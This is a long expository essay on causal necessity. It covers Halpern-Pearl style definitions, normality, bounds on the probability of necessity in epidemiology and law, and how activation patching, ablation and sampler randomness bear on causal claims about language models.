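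| Variables for the tracks | Is the flip a cause? Original and updated | Is the flip a cause? Modified |
|---|---|---|
| One, for which track the train takes | No | No |
| Two, for whether each track is blocked | Yes | No |
| Two, for whether the train travels on each track | Yes | Yes |

If the model has variables for whether the tracks are blocked, the original and updated versions count the flip as a cause, because they let us suppose that the left-hand track was blocked, and the arrival then depends on the flip. If the model has variables for which track the train travels on, even the modified version counts the flip as a cause. We can hold fixed the fact that the train did not travel on the left-hand track. If we then leave the switch pointing left, the train is on neither track and never arrives.

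The verdict on the forest fire can change in the same way. Suppose we add variables for whether the fire came from lightning alone, from the match alone, or from both. If we hold "lightning alone" and "match alone" fixed at their actual value of 0, removing either the lightning or the match prevents the fire, so each becomes a cause under the modified version. If we instead add only "match alone", so that the fire occurs when there is lightning or when that variable is 1, the lightning is a cause and the match is neither a cause nor part of one.

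Halpern considers this a strength. If a model includes variables for how the fire came about, that suggests its author cares about how it came about. This is reasonable for someone choosing a question to investigate, but much less so in a courtroom, where the arsonist's lawyer could get him acquitted by choosing the right variables. Hitchcock's definition requires an "appropriate" model, but without a test of appropriateness, the dispute just becomes one about which models are appropriate.

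### The same equations, different judgements

People can also judge two cases differently when the equations have the same form. In the case of the unnecessary antidote, let A be 1 if the bodyguard puts in the antidote, N be 1 if the assassin uses no poison, and S be 1 if the man survives:

S = max(A, N)

A (the antidote) and N (no poison) are both 1, and the case has the same form as the forest fire with lightning and a match. Under the modified version, the antidote and the absence of poison together cause the man's survival, just as the lightning and the match together cause the fire. If we treat parts of causes as causes to get the right answer about the match, we also have to say that the antidote helped save the man.

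The engineer's switch has the same problem. In one of Hitchcock's examples, a trainee assassin shoots the victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had not. If we treat the supervisor's readiness as part of the background, she fires if and only if the trainee does not, and the victim dies if either fires. Likewise, the train takes the left-hand track if and only if the engineer does not flip the switch, and it arrives if it takes either track. The equations match, yet people say that the trainee caused the death and deny that the flip caused the arrival. No definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can fit both judgements.

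### The reply from normality

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that people also consider what is normal. On their proposal, a witness counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. A forest with neither lightning nor an arsonist is normal, so the match and the lightning still count as causes. A situation where the assassin uses poison and the bodyguard does nothing is arguably not as normal as what happened, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. Neither does the switch, since trains do not normally vanish when the switch points left.

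Normality also helps with a case that all three versions get wrong. This time the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the man dies, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of his survival. Most people find this unreasonable, because the antidote only counteracted a danger that it had created. In the witness, the assassin poisons the coffee without the antidote being there, which contradicts the story, so Halpern excludes it as abnormal.

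But the same reasoning seems to rule out Suzy's throw as a cause under the modified version. In that version's witness for Suzy, she does not throw, Billy throws accurately, and his rock still fails to hit a bottle standing in its path. That contradicts the story as plainly as the vanishing train does. The original version has a more ordinary witness, in which neither child throws, but the modified version cannot use it because Billy did throw. A defender of normality therefore has to explain why Billy's unexplained miss is acceptable and the train's disappearance is not.

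The normality condition also does not always stop the more permissive versions from counting too many things as causes. Suppose both tracks are blocked and the train does not arrive. The original and updated versions count the flip as a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because the train would have got through if the left-hand track had been clear and the engineer had left the switch alone. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so the normality condition does not exclude this witness.

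Normality also does not make a condition any more or less necessary, though it can help explain which necessary conditions people call causes. Suppose someone's flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen had. Many people call only the gardener's neglect a cause, since watering the flowers was his job. Some philosophers add a condition to the definition of causation to match this judgement. Lewis held that both omissions were causes, but that we have no reason to mention the Queen's. On either view, both omissions were necessary in the circumstances.

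### One definition or several

All of this work tests definitions against people's judgements about examples. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) questions that method by examining seven definitions that Andreas and Günther have proposed over several years. In their early papers, Andreas and Günther distinguished the backup assassin from the engineer's switch using only the structure of the models. In more recent papers, they rely partly on a condition about deviancy, a form of normality. Roughly, we may disregard the supervisor's readiness to shoot because it violates a moral norm.

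Beckers continues the story to show a problem with the recent definitions. The victim survives the shot and reaches a hospital, where a trainee surgeon removes the bullet. If she had not, her supervisor would have operated. The model has the same structure as before, and it seems just as clear that the trainee's action caused the outcome. But a supervisor who stands ready to help is following a norm, not violating one, so the definitions imply that the trainee did not cause the patient's survival. Beckers concludes that judgements cannot serve as fixed data when their own defenders have revised them.

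Beckers also proves that several apparently rival theories are equivalent. Andreas and Günther present their latest definition as factual. To apply it, we start from a description that leaves open whether the cause and effect occur, add the cause, and see whether the effect follows. Beckers shows that this gives the same result in every model as their 2024 regularity theory, and as a version that explicitly supposes the cause is absent. Theories that agree on every case may still differ about what makes a causal claim true, but Beckers replies that Andreas and Günther have not explained this difference or why it should matter. His proofs show that we cannot use examples to choose between the three theories. But all three start from structural equations, so the proofs leave open whether those equations describe regularities or facts about what would have happened.

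Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and aims to show that his is useful. Beckers thinks that a definition needs a more systematic foundation than intuitions, and he recommends a single definition in his work on sufficiency. The alternative is to accept several definitions because they answer different questions. This view fits well with Halpern's example of a polluted river, in which company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

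| Amount enough to kill the fish | But-for causes | Modified version | Original and updated versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B | A and B, separately | A and B, separately |
| 80 kg | A only | A only | A, and B if A could have dumped, say, 50 kg |
| 50 kg | Neither | A and B as a pair | A and B, separately |

An inspector who wants to know whether stopping one company would have saved the fish needs the but-for test. If 50 kilograms were enough to kill the fish, the modified version also shows that saving them would have required stopping both companies. A court that does not want each company to avoid liability by blaming the other may prefer a definition that counts each one as a cause by itself. These answers are compatible as long as each is given with what was held fixed.

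Some differences between the definitions are harder to justify. When 80 kilograms are enough, whether the original version counts company B as a cause depends on what company A could have dumped but did not, and Halpern doubts that a court should care about this. He suggests measuring B's degree of blame instead, which takes into account how much B knew about A's dumping. People may also be tempted to choose whichever definition gives the result they want. The best safeguard is to choose the definition, and the variables it may hold fixed, before working out the result.

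## Whether necessity can be known from data

A claim of necessity that states its contrast and what it holds fixed is definite enough to be true or false, but finding out which is hard, even for a plain but-for claim. Suppose Ann has a headache, takes an aspirin, and feels better half an hour later. Was the aspirin necessary for her recovery?

Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, describe Ann's case with two potential outcomes. R₁ is 1 if her headache goes away when she takes aspirin, and R₀ is 1 if it goes away when she does not. She took the aspirin and recovered, so we know that R₁ = 1. The aspirin was necessary if R₀ = 0, meaning that her headache would not have gone away without it. But we cannot observe R₀, because she took the aspirin. For any single occurrence, we can observe the outcome with the cause or without it, but not both.

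Courts face the same problem. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. Pfizer won. The court thought the general claim could be considered only for the highest dose, and found that the plaintiffs had not established the individual claim in either test case.

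Data on similar women can help a woman who is deciding whether to take Lipitor predict what will happen if she does. Once she has taken the drug and developed diabetes, we know that both events happened but not whether she would have developed diabetes without the drug, and no data on other women record that.

### Three ways round the obstacle

One way to find out whether a cause was necessary is to use known laws to calculate what would have happened without it. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when the driver presses the brake pedal, 30 metres from a pedestrian, but the brakes fail and the car hits the pedestrian. Working brakes that slowed the car by 8 metres per second every second would have stopped it in 25 metres, so the failure was necessary for the crash. This calculation assumes that we have the right law and the right facts, including the speed and the moment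 when the driver pressed the pedal, and nobody has equations like these for Ann's headache.

Another way is to repeat the test on the same unit. Ann could skip the aspirin the next time she has a headache. We can learn about her first headache from the second only if she and her circumstances are the same in every way that matters and the earlier aspirin has left no lasting effect. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000), Tian and Pearl make a similar assumption of constancy. They consider it reasonable for physical devices and for patients, whose genes and physical characteristics change little over a short time. They consider it less reasonable for economies and accept that it fails in quantum mechanics. Repetition is no use when the outcome is death. It works unusually well for neural networks because a researcher can rerun them on the same input.

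The third way is to compare randomly assigned groups. If a coin toss decides who gets aspirin, the two groups should be alike on average, so the untreated group shows what would have happened to the treated group without aspirin. This assumes that the assignment is independent of how people would respond. Applying the result to Ann also assumes that she is comparable to the people in the trial. Dawid and colleagues imagine a trial in which 30 per cent of people who take aspirin recover within half an hour, compared with 12 per cent of those who don't. These rates are enough for Ann to decide whether to take aspirin, but if she takes it and recovers, she can't tell from them whether she would have recovered anyway.

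### The probability of necessity

Since we usually cannot settle the individual question, Pearl proposed in 1999 that we ask how probable necessity is. The *probability of necessity*, or PN, is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the cause, given that both in fact occurred. If X is the cause and Y the outcome:

PN = P(Y would not have occurred without X | X and Y both occurred)

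For Ann, this is the probability that R₀ = 0, given that she took aspirin and recovered. The related *probability of sufficiency* is the probability that someone who had neither the cause nor the outcome would have had the outcome if the cause had been present. The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the probability that a person would have the outcome with the cause and not without it.

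PN measures but-for necessity. In *Kingston*, each of the merged fires has a PN of 0, however much it contributed. Tian and Pearl accept that PN is too crude when intermediate steps matter, and refer readers to Halpern and Pearl's work for those cases.

Even a perfect randomised trial does not usually determine PN. It does limit the possible values, however. Let t be the proportion of treated people who have the outcome, and u the proportion of untreated people who have it. Then:

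lowest PN = max(0, t − u) / t

highest PN = min(t, 1 − u) / t

The lower bound holds because at most a proportion u would have the outcome without treatment, so at least t − u of the treated cases needed the treatment. The upper bound holds because only a proportion 1 − u would not have the outcome without treatment, so at most 1 − u needed the treatment. Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds are sharp, so narrowing them requires more data or stronger assumptions.

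### One trial, many possible answers

Suppose the outcome occurs in 60 per cent of treated people and 50 per cent of untreated people. To see what this leaves open, sort 100 people into four types by how they would respond:

- **Always:** they have the outcome with or without treatment.
- **Caused:** they have it only with treatment.
- **Prevented:** they have it only without treatment.
- **Never:** they don't have it either way.

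If we treated all 100, the "always" and "caused" people would have the outcome, so these two types must add up to 60. If we treated nobody, the "always" and "prevented" people would have it, so those two types must add up to 50. Many combinations meet both conditions.

| Always | Caused | Prevented | Never | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 10/60 = 1/6 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30/60 = 1/2 |
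| 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 50/60 = 5/6 |

A treated person who has the outcome is one of the 60 in the first two columns, and the treatment was necessary only if that person is in the second column. So PN can be anywhere from 1/6 to 5/6. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because all three rows imply the same percentages.

The treatment changes the outcome for 10 people in the first row and 90 in the last, where its effect on 40 people is the opposite of its effect on the other 50. The average effect is 10 percentage points in both rows.

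### When treatment never prevents the outcome

We can rule out the lower rows by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that the treatment never prevents the outcome in anyone. The "prevented" column must then be 0. That leaves 50 people in "always" and 10 in "caused", so PN is exactly 1/6. In general, for a randomised trial:

PN = (t − u) / t

Epidemiologists often call this quantity the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl object to the name because the formula only compares two rates. It measures how many cases are attributable to the treatment only if there is no confounding and the treatment never prevents the outcome. They complain that people who use the formula rarely state these assumptions.

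Monotonicity is easy to believe for some causes, such as a bullet wound. For drugs it is often doubtful, because a drug that harms some patients may protect others. The 60/50 trial cannot test it, since the trial's results fit both the first row and the last. A partial test is possible if we also have records of outcomes among people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. If treatment never prevents the outcome, the overall rate in those records can't be lower than the trial's untreated rate or higher than its treated rate. Provided the people in the trial and the records come from the same population, a rate outside that range refutes monotonicity, but a rate inside it doesn't prove monotonicity.

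### Adding records of what people chose

Such records can also narrow the bounds on PN even if we don't assume monotonicity. Suppose we have the 60/50 trial and records of 100 similar people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. The outcome occurred in 40 of the 50 who took it and 15 of the 50 who refused it.

1. According to the trial, 50 of the 100 would have had the outcome if nobody had taken the treatment.
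2. Fifteen of those 50 are people who refused it, so the remaining 35 are people who took it.
3. So of the 50 people who took the treatment, 35 would have had the outcome without it and 15 would not.
4. Forty of them actually had the outcome. At least 5 of these 40 must have needed the treatment to have it, and at most 15.

PN for the people who chose the treatment is therefore between 5/40 and 15/40, or 1/8 and 3/8. We need both the trial and the records to get these bounds. Treatment in the trial was assigned at random, so we can't see from it what each person would have chosen, and the people in the records who refused treatment may have differed from those who accepted it.

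Tian and Pearl give an extreme example, an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who chose to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it. Among patients who chose for themselves whether to take it, 2 in every 1,000 users and 28 in every 1,000 non-users died. The manufacturer's lawyer could use the trial to put the probability that Mr. A would have survived without the drug at (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5 per cent.

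But in a group of 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, half took it. Two users and 28 non-users died. Based on the trial, we would expect 28 deaths in the whole group if no one had taken the drug. The non-users account for all 28, so none of the users would have died without the drug. The two who died would therefore have lived, and PN is 1. Tian and Pearl's explanation is that patients who were going to die anyway avoided the drug.

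They admit that they contrived these numbers. Because the outcome is so rare, a small error in either study can also change the answer completely. If 15 rather than 14 in every 1,000 patients had died without the drug in the trial, we would expect 30 of the 2,000 to die without it, including two of the users. Those two could be the users who died or two others whom the drug saved, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1.

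### What more knowledge and more data can do

*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) extends these methods by giving explicit bounds for treatments and outcomes that take more than two values. Such bounds can still be wide, but knowing something about the causes of the outcome can narrow them.

The gain can be large if the average hides differences between groups. In *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, Shu, Lei and Li (2026) invent a study of 900 people and a drug meant to prevent diabetes. They ask what share of people would stay healthy if they took the drug regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally, and develop diabetes if they never took it. Using data on family history reduces the maximum possible share from 55.1 per cent to 3.3 per cent.

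The reason is that one part of the pattern is rare in each family-history group. Among people with no known family history, only 1 in 30 of those who never took the drug developed diabetes. Among those with an affected second-degree relative, only 1 in 30 regular users stayed healthy. Among those with an affected parent or sibling, only 1 in 30 occasional users developed prediabetes. So no more than 1 in 30 people in any group can show the whole pattern, assuming that family history accounts for all the confounding.

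Earlier methods usually required a complete *causal diagram*, which shows which variables affect which others. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, need only part of one. They treat each known fact as a constraint and compute the highest and lowest probabilities that satisfy all the constraints. The only known fact may be that certain background variables are not effects of the treatment. In 1,000 simulated cases with six such variables, the average width of the bounds on PNS fell from 0.397 to 0.317. Using only the most helpful variable would have reduced it to 0.325, which is most of the improvement.

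The same method works for PN. It can also use variables that lie between the treatment and the outcome, but this makes the search harder. Xie and Li warn that the search may stop at a local optimum, which could make the reported bounds narrower than the evidence justifies.

Monotonicity helps less when the outcome is a measurement rather than a yes or no. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4,642 births in Pennsylvania to estimate how likely it is that a baby who weighed at least 3,000 grams, and whose mother did not smoke, would have weighed less than 2,500 grams if she had smoked. The estimated bounds are 6.3 and 14.3 per cent. If smoking never increases birth weight, the upper bound falls to 8.8 per cent, but the probability is still not determined exactly, because smoking could have reduced a baby's weight without bringing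 it below 2,500 grams. Monotonicity would determine the probability exactly if one threshold were used for both weights. All these figures depend on the assumption that the study measured everything that affects both smoking and birth weight, which is a strong assumption because the mothers chose whether to smoke.

Researchers also need enough data to estimate the bounds. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculate that 1,921 people in an experiment and as many in an observational study are enough to estimate the bounds on PNS to within 0.05. An earlier method required 6,147 people in the experiment. PN can require more data because its formula divides by the proportion of people who had both the cause and the outcome, which magnifies any error when that proportion is small. A larger sample makes the estimate of each bound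 more precise but does not narrow the gap between the true bounds.

### "More likely than not"

In a civil case, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's action more likely than not caused the harm. If that means but-for causation, PN has to be above one half. Courts have often instead required a *relative risk* above 2. The relative risk is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people.

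There is a good reason for this if nothing confounds the comparison. The lower bound on PN is then:

PN ≥ 1 − 1 / relative risk

If exposure doubles the risk, at most half of the exposed cases would have occurred anyway, so PN is at least one half. If exposure more than doubles the risk, PN is more than one half. In the imagined aspirin trial, the relative risk of recovery is 30/12, or 2.5, so the probability that Ann needed the aspirin is at least 60 per cent, assuming she is like the people in the trial.

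Dawid and colleagues discuss benfluorex, a drug that French authorities withdrew after evidence linked it to heart valve disease. A study of more than a million diabetic patients found that users were 3.1 times as likely as non-users to be hospitalised with this disease. If confounding did not affect that figure, the probability of necessity (PN) for a comparable patient would be at least 68 per cent. But the study did not assign patients to the drug at random, and its adjustments for other differences were fairly crude, so a court could not simply take 68 per cent as the minimum.

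A relative risk below 2 does not show that PN is below one half. In the 60/50 trial, the relative risk is only 1.2, but PN could be as high as 5/6. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland warned against this inference in 1989, as Dawid and colleagues report. In the title of a later paper, cited in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024), Greenland called the mistaken use of relative risk "a methodologic error that has become a social problem".

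A defendant who relies on a low relative risk therefore needs a further argument, such as evidence that the exposure never protects anyone. If that is true and there is no confounding, a relative risk below 2 means that PN is below one half. The plaintiff also needs a further argument, because a low relative risk does not show that PN is above one half. For PN to reach 5/6 in the trial, the treatment would have to prevent the outcome in 40 out of 100 people, and a court could reasonably ask for some evidence that it does.

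Relative risk can also fail to show harm when an exposure makes a disease start earlier. Suppose an exposure causes everyone who would have developed a disease at 70 to develop it at 60. A study that counts cases up to the age of 75 would find a relative risk of 1, although every exposed patient lost ten healthy years. The exposure was necessary for these patients to have the disease by 65, but not by 75.

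Sometimes the choice of comparison is a value judgement that data cannot settle. When governments sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, a possible defence was that smokers die younger and so cost health services less. Dawid and colleagues report that courts have usually refused to hear this defence. In doing so, the courts compare the actual world with one in which people smoke less and are healthier but live no longer. They choose that comparison by deciding what companies should pay for.

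### Dawid's objection and Pearl's reply

Pearl's definition of PN assumes that it makes sense to talk about both of Ann's potential outcomes together. The statistician Philip Dawid has long been wary of this assumption, and in 2000 he published "Causal inference without counterfactuals". The table of response types illustrates his objection. The rows differ in how often the treatment was necessary, but no trial of the treatment could tell them apart, because nobody is both treated and untreated on the same occasion. Any single figure for PN therefore depends partly on assumptions that the data cannot test. Dawid and colleagues conclude that a question about the cause of a particular effect may not have a well-determined answer.

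Dawid also holds that we don't need counterfactuals to decide what to do. Ann only needs to compare a 30 per cent chance of recovery with a 12 per cent chance, and the number of people who would recover either way makes no difference to her choice.

The manufacturer in Tian and Pearl's lawsuit example raises a cruder version of the objection, dismissing claims about what would have happened as "purely metaphysical". Tian and Pearl reply that the two studies together answer the question about Mr. A without any assumption about how the drug works. Data can therefore provide evidence about a counterfactual claim, and occasionally settle it, even though nobody observes both potential outcomes.

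They also argue that some counterfactuals are predictions in another form. Suppose Mr. B survived without the drug and is thinking of taking it. The probability that he would have died with it is also his risk of dying if he starts now, as long as his susceptibility has not changed. The data put this risk between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent, and researchers could check it by giving the drug to a random sample of surviving non-users. This argument works for Mr. B but not for Mr. A, because nobody can run a trial on patients who have already died.

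Each side has accepted much of what the other says. Dawid and Musio grant that counterfactuals are needed to analyse the causes of a particular effect, although they think the results are partly arbitrary. Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2014), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, adopt Pearl's formula for PN under the name "probability of causation". Tian and Pearl concede that frequencies alone do not determine PN, even without confounding. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) calls bounds on PN the best inference available without further information, and Tian and Pearl regard theirs as the most that statistical methods can extract from the data.

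Pearl and Dawid differ over what the bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) mean. In Pearl's models, the equations and the background facts settle how each person would respond, so everyone belongs to one of the four response types and PN has a true value even if we cannot find it. Dawid allows that there may be no such value. If chance plays a real part in whether a headache goes away, there may be no fact about whether Ann's would have gone away without the aspirin.

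A court can ignore this disagreement when both bounds are on the same side of one half. If the bounds are 1/6 and 5/6, the judge still has to decide who wins, using a rule about who bears the burden of proof.

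## What changing a component in a network shows

Much research on how language models produce their answers relies on running a model twice on the same input, once normally and once with a single value changed, and comparing the results.

A language model reads a text and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers change components such as single neurons, whole layers, and attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

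### From "is" to "are"

Mueller illustrates the method with grammatical agreement. After "The manager", a model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The managers" it should prefer "are". To find out whether some component was necessary for the preference for "is", a researcher can use *activation patching*:

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the component's activation.
2. Run the model on "The manager" and record the logits of "is" and "are".
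3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the logits from the second and third steps.

This is a but-for test in which the saved activation is the contrast. If "are" now has the higher logit, the model would have given "are" the higher logit if the component's activation had been the one from "The managers".

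### The value that stands for absence

The saved activation is only one possible replacement value. A zero *ablation* sets the activation to 0, a mean ablation sets it to its average over a sample of ordinary text, and a resampled ablation sets it to its value on a randomly chosen, unrelated text.

An invented model with two components shows how much the choice matters. N responds to whether the subject is singular or plural, and V to whether a verb is likely to come next. The model picks whichever of three words has the highest logit:

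logit of "is" = 2V + 5 − N

logit of "are" = 2V + N − 5

logit of "of" = 6

On "The manager", N is 2 and V is 3, so the logits are 9, 3 and 6, and the model outputs "is". On "The managers", N is 6 and V is still 3, so it outputs "are". Over ordinary text, N averages 4 and V averages 1. The table shows the word the model outputs after "The manager" when we replace one of the two activations.

| Replacement value | Replacing N | Replacing V |
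|---|---|---|
| Zero | "is" | "of" |
| Mean | "is" | "of" |
| Resampled from an unrelated text | "are" if the new value is above 5, otherwise "is" | "is" if the new value is above 1.5, otherwise "of" |
| Patched from "The managers" | "are" | "is" |

N was necessary for "is" if its absence means the value for a plural subject, but not if it means zero or the average. The reverse is true of V. None of these results is mistaken, because each method compares the actual activation with a different value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses a typical value, and the patch uses the value for a plural subject. Resampling uses a different comparison value for each draw, so its result over many draws is an average.

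Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation of zero has no special meaning, so zero is not a natural choice. Mueller makes an exception for units whose default value is 0, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This tool redescribes a layer's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. For those features, zero corresponds to Suzy standing still.

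Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching because it lets a researcher choose what to vary. For example, a model given "The Colosseum is in" should answer "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that deal with the language. Neither patch will find a component whose activation is the same on the original sentence and the one patched from, like V in the invented model. So a component may be necessary for the answer relative to some other alternative, even if a particular patch has no effect.

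### Whether the word changed or only its score

Setting N to its mean of 4 reduces the lead of "is" over "are" from 6 to 2, but the model still picks "is". So N's actual value was necessary for a lead that large, but not for the model to pick "is". A report that an ablation "reduced performance" often supports only a claim about the size of the lead.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between two logits, since most answers depend on many components that each contribute a little. A measure that records only whether the word changed can make all of these components look unimportant, or make one look like the only one that matters because its effect happened to be just enough to change the word. Probabilities can also mislead, because adding 2 to a logit may raise the word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

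For a claim about the word itself, though, the threshold is what counts, as it was in the committee's 11–0 vote.

### Noising and denoising

The experiment on "The manager" uses *noising*. It starts from a *clean* run, which gives the answer under study, and replaces one activation with its value from a *corrupted* run, here the run on "The managers". *Denoising* starts from the corrupted run and restores one clean activation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of which activations were necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of which were sufficient to restore it.

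The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B are each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and they feed a third component, C. The model gives the clean answer if C is 1. C may need both A and B to be 1 (an AND) or at least one of them (an OR).

| Run | A | B | C if it needs both (AND) | C if either is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 0, so the test finds A | 1, so the test misses A |
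| Clean, with B noised | 1 | 0 | 0, so the test finds B | 1, so the test misses B |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0, so the test misses A | 1, so the test finds A |
| Corrupted, with B denoised | 0 | 1 | 0, so the test misses B | 1, so the test finds B |

These cases have the same structure as the two forest examples, with A and B in place of the lightning and the match. Denoising A shows that C depends on A when B is held at 0, a value B did not have in the clean run. The original Halpern-Pearl definition allows B to be held at such a value, but the modified one does not. A component found only by denoising may therefore be a cause of the clean answer under some definitions, but it was not necessary in the circumstances.

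Sufficiency in this sense is also limited, because the restored activation is enough only in combination with everything the two runs share, which is nearly everything for "The manager" and "The managers". The activation also carries the effects of all earlier processing in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring that neuron brings back "Prize" even though the head is still corrupted, because the neuron's saved activation already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron.

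Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this asymmetry to sort the connections in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They classed a connection as part of an AND if only noising found it, and as part of an OR if only denoising did. If both tests found it, they classed it as part of an "adder", where each connection contributes separately. They then removed one or two connections into the same component:

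- In an AND, removing one did about as much damage as removing two.
- In an OR, removing one did little.
- In an adder, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

The result for the ORs follows partly from the selection method, since Chen and colleagues chose those connections because noising them made little difference. The sorting also misclassifies some adders if noising picks out many more connections than denoising, or the reverse.

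Most methods for finding a *circuit*, the part of a network that carries out a task, rely on noising. Some remove connections one at a time and keep only those whose removal matters. If A and B form an OR and such a method tests A first, removing A changes nothing, so the method discards it. B then becomes essential, so the method keeps it. The resulting circuit reproduces the model's answer but leaves out half of the OR, and which half depends on the order of the search. In tests on three tasks, including grammatical agreement, Chen and colleagues found that deleting a circuit did more damage if they had used both noising and denoising to find it, even when the circuits were the same size.

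### Averages and single cases

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that experiments of this kind usually do not establish necessity. They use Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs: whether A is associated with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to answer questions on a higher one. Patching studies typically report an average effect over many prompts, which is second-rung evidence. Necessity is a third-rung claim because it means that the output for a particular input would have changed without the component.

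Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models. In 53.5 per cent of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The figure falls to 47 per cent if phrases such as "the circuit" are read only as names, without implying that no other circuit exists. Language models labelled the claims, and seven of them agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was. Joshi and colleagues warn that the figure measures how readers might take the wording and is not evidence that the findings are unreliable.

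The review can't settle whether ablation shows necessity, because its coding rules assume that it doesn't. They list "necessary for behaviour", when based on an ablation, as a standard example of a claim one rung above what the evidence supports.

The argument is correct that averages don't determine how often a component was necessary. Suppose a model answers "is" on 60 out of 100 prompts, and on 50 after a component is ablated. Those totals only place the probability of necessity between 1/6 and 5/6, as in the drug trial with the same percentages. But here a researcher can run every prompt with and without the ablation, so the experiment also produces a pair of results for each prompt. If 30 of the 60 prompts lose the answer "is" after the ablation, the component was necessary for that answer on exactly those 30.

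Joshi and colleagues also object that a counterfactual requires a structural model, which patching does not supply. In Pearl's method, we first use what happened to infer the background conditions of the case, then make the change, and then work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that standard patching carries out only the second step. Their example is a model that answers "Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is in". The counterfactual question is what it would have answered if its fifth layer had had the activations it has on "The Colosseum is in".

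A deterministic network has no hidden background conditions to infer, so the first step is trivial. The network's equations are the structural model, and rerunning them with the fifth layer overwritten gives the exact counterfactual answer. Joshi and colleagues' coding rules classify claims of the form "for this prompt, had the activation been x" as third-rung claims.

Their objection still applies to claims about concepts. The network's equations contain activations but no variable for "the subject is singular". The claim that the network would have output "are" if it had represented the subject as plural therefore requires a further model that links that concept to the activations, and rerunning the network does not provide one.

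### When chance picks the word

Chatbots usually have a separate step, the sampler, that draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. The input and the weights alone then don't determine the output, so the random draw is a background condition to hold fixed.

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6, the sampler draws "is", and ablating a component would have lowered that probability to 0.5. We can calculate the ablation's effect on the probability exactly, but to know whether the component was necessary for the word, we also have to know what the sampler would have drawn after the ablation.

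Suppose that ablating a component lowers the probability of "is" from 0.6 to 0.5, and that the sampler picks a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "is" if the number is below that probability. If the number was 0.55, the model would have produced a different word after the ablation, so the component was necessary. If it was 0.3, the model would still have produced "is", so the component was not necessary. A second sampler could work the same way in the normal run but, after the ablation, output "is" only if the number is 0.5 or higher. The probabilities of "is" would still be 0.6 and 0.5, but the component would now be necessary if the number was 0.3 and not if it was 0.55.

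| What happens to the randomness after the ablation | Chance that the component was necessary for "is" |
|---|---|
| Same number, and low numbers still give "is" | 1/6 |
| A fresh number | 1/2 |
| Same number, but high numbers now give "is" | 5/6 |

We can't determine which row is right by measuring the model's probabilities. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) make the same point in general terms, that what a model would have written is undetermined until someone specifies how the sampler works. They use a method called Gumbel-Max, in which the sampler adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The sampler reuses the same random numbers to generate the counterfactual text.

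This sampler has counterfactual stability, which means that it switches from the token it drew to another one only if the change has made the other token relatively more likely. If there are only two possible tokens and a change raises the probability of the drawn one from 0.6 to 0.7, the sampler keeps it. If the change instead lowers the probability to 0.5, the sampler switches in one case out of six, as in the first row of the table.

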